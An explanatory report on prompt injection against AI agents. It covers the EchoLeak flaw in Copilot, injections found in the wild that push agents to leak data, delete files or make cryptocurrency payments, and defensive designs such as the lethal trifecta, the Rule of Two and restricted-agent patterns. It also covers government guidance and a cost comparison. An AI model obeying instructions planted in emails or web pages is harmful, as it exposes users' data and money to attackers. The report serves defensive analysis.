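The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a single email could have made Copilot leak a company's internal files to an outsider. The employee who received it didn't have to click anything, only to keep using Copilot. The security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call this the first known case of a prompt injection weaponised to take data from a product in use, but only researchers are known to have used it.

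OWASP's 2026 list puts prompt injection first despite its low rank in the incident record. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' opinions for the rest. First place therefore mostly reflects how worried practitioners are. OWASP explains the low incident rank by saying that companies "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). That is plausible for companies with large security teams, but the same explanation would fit any feared attack that rarely happened, so it needs separate evidence.

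Criminals seem to be experimenting with prompt injection more than running organized campaigns. Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion web pages for text aimed at AI systems. Much of it was harmless, such as pranks and notices telling agents to keep out, and some was meant to make AI assistants promote a business. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but they didn't use the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

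Google would probably have missed a careful attacker, because its search began with familiar phrases and the archive leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. The search also counted attempts, not how often agents obeyed them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but did find templates shared between sites, which suggests that people are sharing tools.

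By the summer, some attackers were clearly after money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminal forums selling tools that put injections into emails, documents and calendar invitations, from about $150 a month. The tools may do less than advertised, and Proofpoint still rarely saw these attacks in use. It guesses that criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people works so well.

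Prompt injections can also come from legitimate businesses. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for data from users' machines, to combat abuse of its services, and said in December 2026 that it would stop.

### What a low count can hide

An injection that steals data may leave the victim with nothing to report. With EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Microsoft could search its records afterwards, but a small company that runs its own agent may keep no record of what the model read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar problem with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An attacker who gains control of it can approve payments under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the company takes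 longer to notice.

The number of incidents also depends on how many agents are worth attacking. If only one company in a hundred lets an agent send money, thieves have few targets, and a low count is weak evidence of what would happen if all hundred did.

Some past flaws did little damage at first but were exploited much more heavily years later. The Concept macro virus did little damage in 1995, but the much more disruptive Melissa followed four years later. Automated SQL injection attacks surged about ten years after the *Phrack* article. Spectre has led to almost no known thefts in eight years, but an attacker has to run code on the victim's machine first. Sending an email can be enough to exploit prompt injection, as with macros, so the history of macros is the better guide.

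### Rules that limit what a fooled model can do

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who fools a model can do anything its tools allow, and to restrict those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules. If the remaining risk is too high for the system's owner, the job may not be a good use for a language model. That last advice is probably the hardest to follow, because by then the owner has usually seen a working demonstration.

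David C also recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads a text, its privileges should drop to those of the person who wrote it. A model that reads an applicant's CV then couldn't approve anyone for interview, because applicants can't.

Taken literally, this rule would also stop the recruiter's software from scoring the CV. A practical version would let the model return only a number from 0 to 10. An applicant might still get an undeserved 10, but couldn't change another applicant's score or read the company's files.

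Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is a quicker test for the risk of data theft. The test is whether an agent can reach private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one prevents the theft. But it can be hard to tell whether one is really gone. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, for example, but EchoLeak's discoverers found another way to get the data out.

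Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers damage as well as theft. In a single session, an agent may have at most two of the following properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must work under human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta adapted the idea from a rule for Chrome's developers, who avoid combining untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges in the same code. They accepted that C++ code would keep having memory flaws and used the rule to try to reduce the harm from each one.

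Willison objected that two properties can be enough to do harm. An agent that reads untrusted web pages and can change files might delete someone's work without accessing any private data. The Rule of Two is a useful first check, but passing it doesn't make an agent safe.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each of their six designs limits what the agent can do.

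| Design | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Using what it finds, and handling requests nobody anticipated |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Changing the plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Comparing documents, or noticing something nobody asked about |
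| Dual model | One model plans without seeing the text, and another reads it without any tools | Planning that depends on what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Open-ended jobs whose steps nobody can specify in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Fitting the answer to the user's exact wording |

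The last design defends against a user who is malicious or has pasted in text from an attacker's website, while the others mainly defend against material from third parties.

How much these losses matter depends on the job. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would rarely make it less useful, because a sender's message shouldn't determine which actions the assistant takes. The landlord's email that a user just wants dealt with is an exception. A fixed plan also doesn't protect the content of each action. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add another message to the plan, but it can change what the boss reads.

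### Restricted products and tired reviewers

Vendors now treat prompt injection as a continuing risk. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve the problem once and move on.

Some products let customers remove part of the trifecta. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, users could run the agent while logged out, so it couldn't reach their accounts. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, announced in February 2026, restricts outside communication, for example by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages. After EchoLeak, Microsoft added options to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's work, according to Reddy and Gujral. These restrictions make the products less useful. A logged-out agent can't use a customer's supermarket account, and Copilot may miss a relevant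 email from a client.

Other products require confirmation before an important action. Anthropic's browser extension, first offered to a small group in August 2025, required the user's approval before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant, and even a careful reader may miss data an attacker has hidden in a draft.

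Office macros are a discouraging precedent for relying on user confirmation, since criminals told people to press the button that enabled them. Confirmation requests are more useful if they are rare and concern something the person can judge, such as whether to send a contract to an unfamiliar address. Containment can make them rarer. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running its coding agent in a sandbox had reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use, since the agent no longer needed permission for actions that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox.

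The research company Gartner went further and advised organisations in December 2025 to block AI browsers for now. Its reasons included prompt injection and the possibility that these browsers may send page contents to their makers' servers. The advice is reasonable for bank staff who handle customers' accounts, but less convincing for someone who uses a separate, logged-out browser to compare train times.

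### What governments advise

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tells organisations to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But it also says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so practice seems to have moved ahead of the advice. The guidance warns against checking an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Organisations should also consider alternatives to agents, including abolishing a repetitive process that has little value.

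Britain's NCSC gives similar but slightly more encouraging advice. It recommends planning for failure and says to "start small", but it also says agents can bring significant benefits in repetitive, well-understood and low-risk work (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). In August 2026 it added interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

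Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the standards institute NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices in October for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents.

European law is stricter but covers less of the problem. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities within 24 hours. Constantin points out that the law governs products, not how companies deploy agents. It may not apply if a company gives a sound product far too much access. The reporting rule could still improve the incident record, at least for flaws in products.

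### An assistant that sends, or one that only drafts

A worked example shows how these considerations combine. All the amounts and rates in it are invented.

A small firm is choosing between two email assistants. One sends replies by itself and saves $6,000 of staff time a year. The other writes drafts for an employee to check and saves $4,000. A successful injection puts confidential information into a reply to the attacker, and each one sent costs the firm $20,000 on average. The employee misses 5% of these replies when checking drafts.

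If $N$ malicious emails arrive each year, a share $s$ of them fool the assistant, and a share $m$ of the resulting replies get past review, the expected annual loss is

$$N \times s \times m \times \$20{,}000.$$

$m$ is 1 for the assistant that sends replies, because nobody reviews them, and 0.05 for the one that drafts them. The net value in the table is the staff time saved minus the expected loss.

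| Success rate | Malicious emails a year | Expected loss, sends | Expected loss, drafts | Net value, sends | Net value, drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $200 | $10 | $5,800 | $3,990 |
| 0.1% | 100 | $2,000 | $100 | $4,000 | $3,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | −$14,000 | $3,000 |
| 1% | 10 | $2,000 | $100 | $4,000 | $3,900 |
| 1% | 100 | $20,000 | $1,000 | −$14,000 | $3,000 |
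| 1% | 1,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | −$194,000 | −$6,000 |

The sending assistant is the better choice only if the firm expects fewer than about one successful injection every nine and a half years. If a model becomes ten times harder to fool, attackers can cancel out the improvement by sending ten times as many emails, which costs them very little. The firm can't control how many of these emails arrive and probably can't estimate the number well.

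The success rates are also uncertain. The lower rate matches that of single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark, but an attacker who has practised against the same assistant could succeed far more often.

Drafting is safer only while the employee pays attention. If the employee overlooks half of the bad drafts after months of harmless ones, the expected loss from 100 malicious emails with a 1% success rate rises from $1,000 to $10,000. The drafting assistant then costs the firm more than it saves. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a laboratory demonstration of this failure. An email assistant drafted messages containing private data and a copy of the injection, and users sent them to other people.

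The calculation also assumes that a draft can leave the firm only when the employee sends it. EchoLeak shows why that assumption needs testing.

The average loss can also obscure the risk of a single ruinous one. If one successful attack in a thousand cost $10 million instead of $20,000, the average loss per successful attack would rise only to about $30,000, but that one loss would close the firm. A small company should therefore also estimate what the worst single failure would cost, and limit the assistant's access until the company could survive that loss. For a vendor, one flaw can also affect all its customers at once. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, before EchoLeak was discovered.

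### The case for deploying early

People who deploy agents now get useful work from them and learn which permissions a job needs. Outside researchers can also test a released product much more easily than a prototype. For example, Aim Labs found EchoLeak in a product already on the market, and Microsoft fixed it within about four months. Learning these lessons now, while most criminal attempts are crude, will probably cause less harm than learning them after criminals have become skilled.

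Deployment also creates pressure for better security. Bill Gates's Trustworthy Computing memo followed the Code Red worm, and David C credits a decade of compromises and data leaks for the better defaults that now protect most websites from SQL injection.

But those breaches mainly got developers to adopt a remedy that had been public since 1998. There is less evidence that pressure leads anyone to invent a new one. Intel and AMD have had strong reasons to remove Spectre since 2018 and haven't managed it. Android is a better example for supporters of early deployment. Google learned from years of data on real flaws that it could concentrate on new code, although the safe languages for writing that code already existed.

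### The case for waiting

The main argument against early deployment is that people come to depend on the unsafe version. Office macros and SS7 both stayed exposed for decades, partly because so many customers and networks relied on them. David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL. By about 2010, it had become a core part of many websites, but few of them had dealt with the risk of SQL injection.

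Late changes aren't always difficult. Chrome could introduce site isolation when billions of people already relied on browsers because the new boundary was mostly invisible to users and web developers. A better boundary inside a language model might be just as easy to introduce. Removing an agent's permission to send email would be harder, because customers would notice immediately.

This favours starting with few permissions over not starting at all. A company whose assistant only drafts messages at first can allow sending later by changing a setting, and by then it will have learned most of what it needed to know. If it allows sending from the start, adding a restriction later may mean rebuilding its customers' routines. However, a vendor whose assistant only drafts may lose customers to one whose assistant does the whole job, which is a reason for large customers and regulators to ask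 for the limits instead of expecting vendors to volunteer them.

### Harm that can be undone

Early deployment is easiest to defend where mistakes are reversible. If an injection makes an agent file an email in the wrong folder or spoil a document that has earlier versions, someone can undo the mistake. But nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has it, and cryptocurrency payments are usually final. Constantin reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list and works for a security company, recommends human approval for anything hard to reverse.

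The historical cases support treating the two kinds of harm differently. The telephone company lost revenue to blue boxes for decades, but it could absorb the losses while it waited for a better network. The patches for MOVEit stopped further thefts through the same flaws, but they couldn't make the data of almost 95 million people private again.

Ordinary software can make some actions reversible. An email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, a bank can delay the first payment to a new account, and a file store can keep deleted documents for thirty days. These measures depend on somebody noticing a harmful action in time, so an agent that works unattended over a weekend needs longer delays, or fewer permissions, than one whose user is watching.
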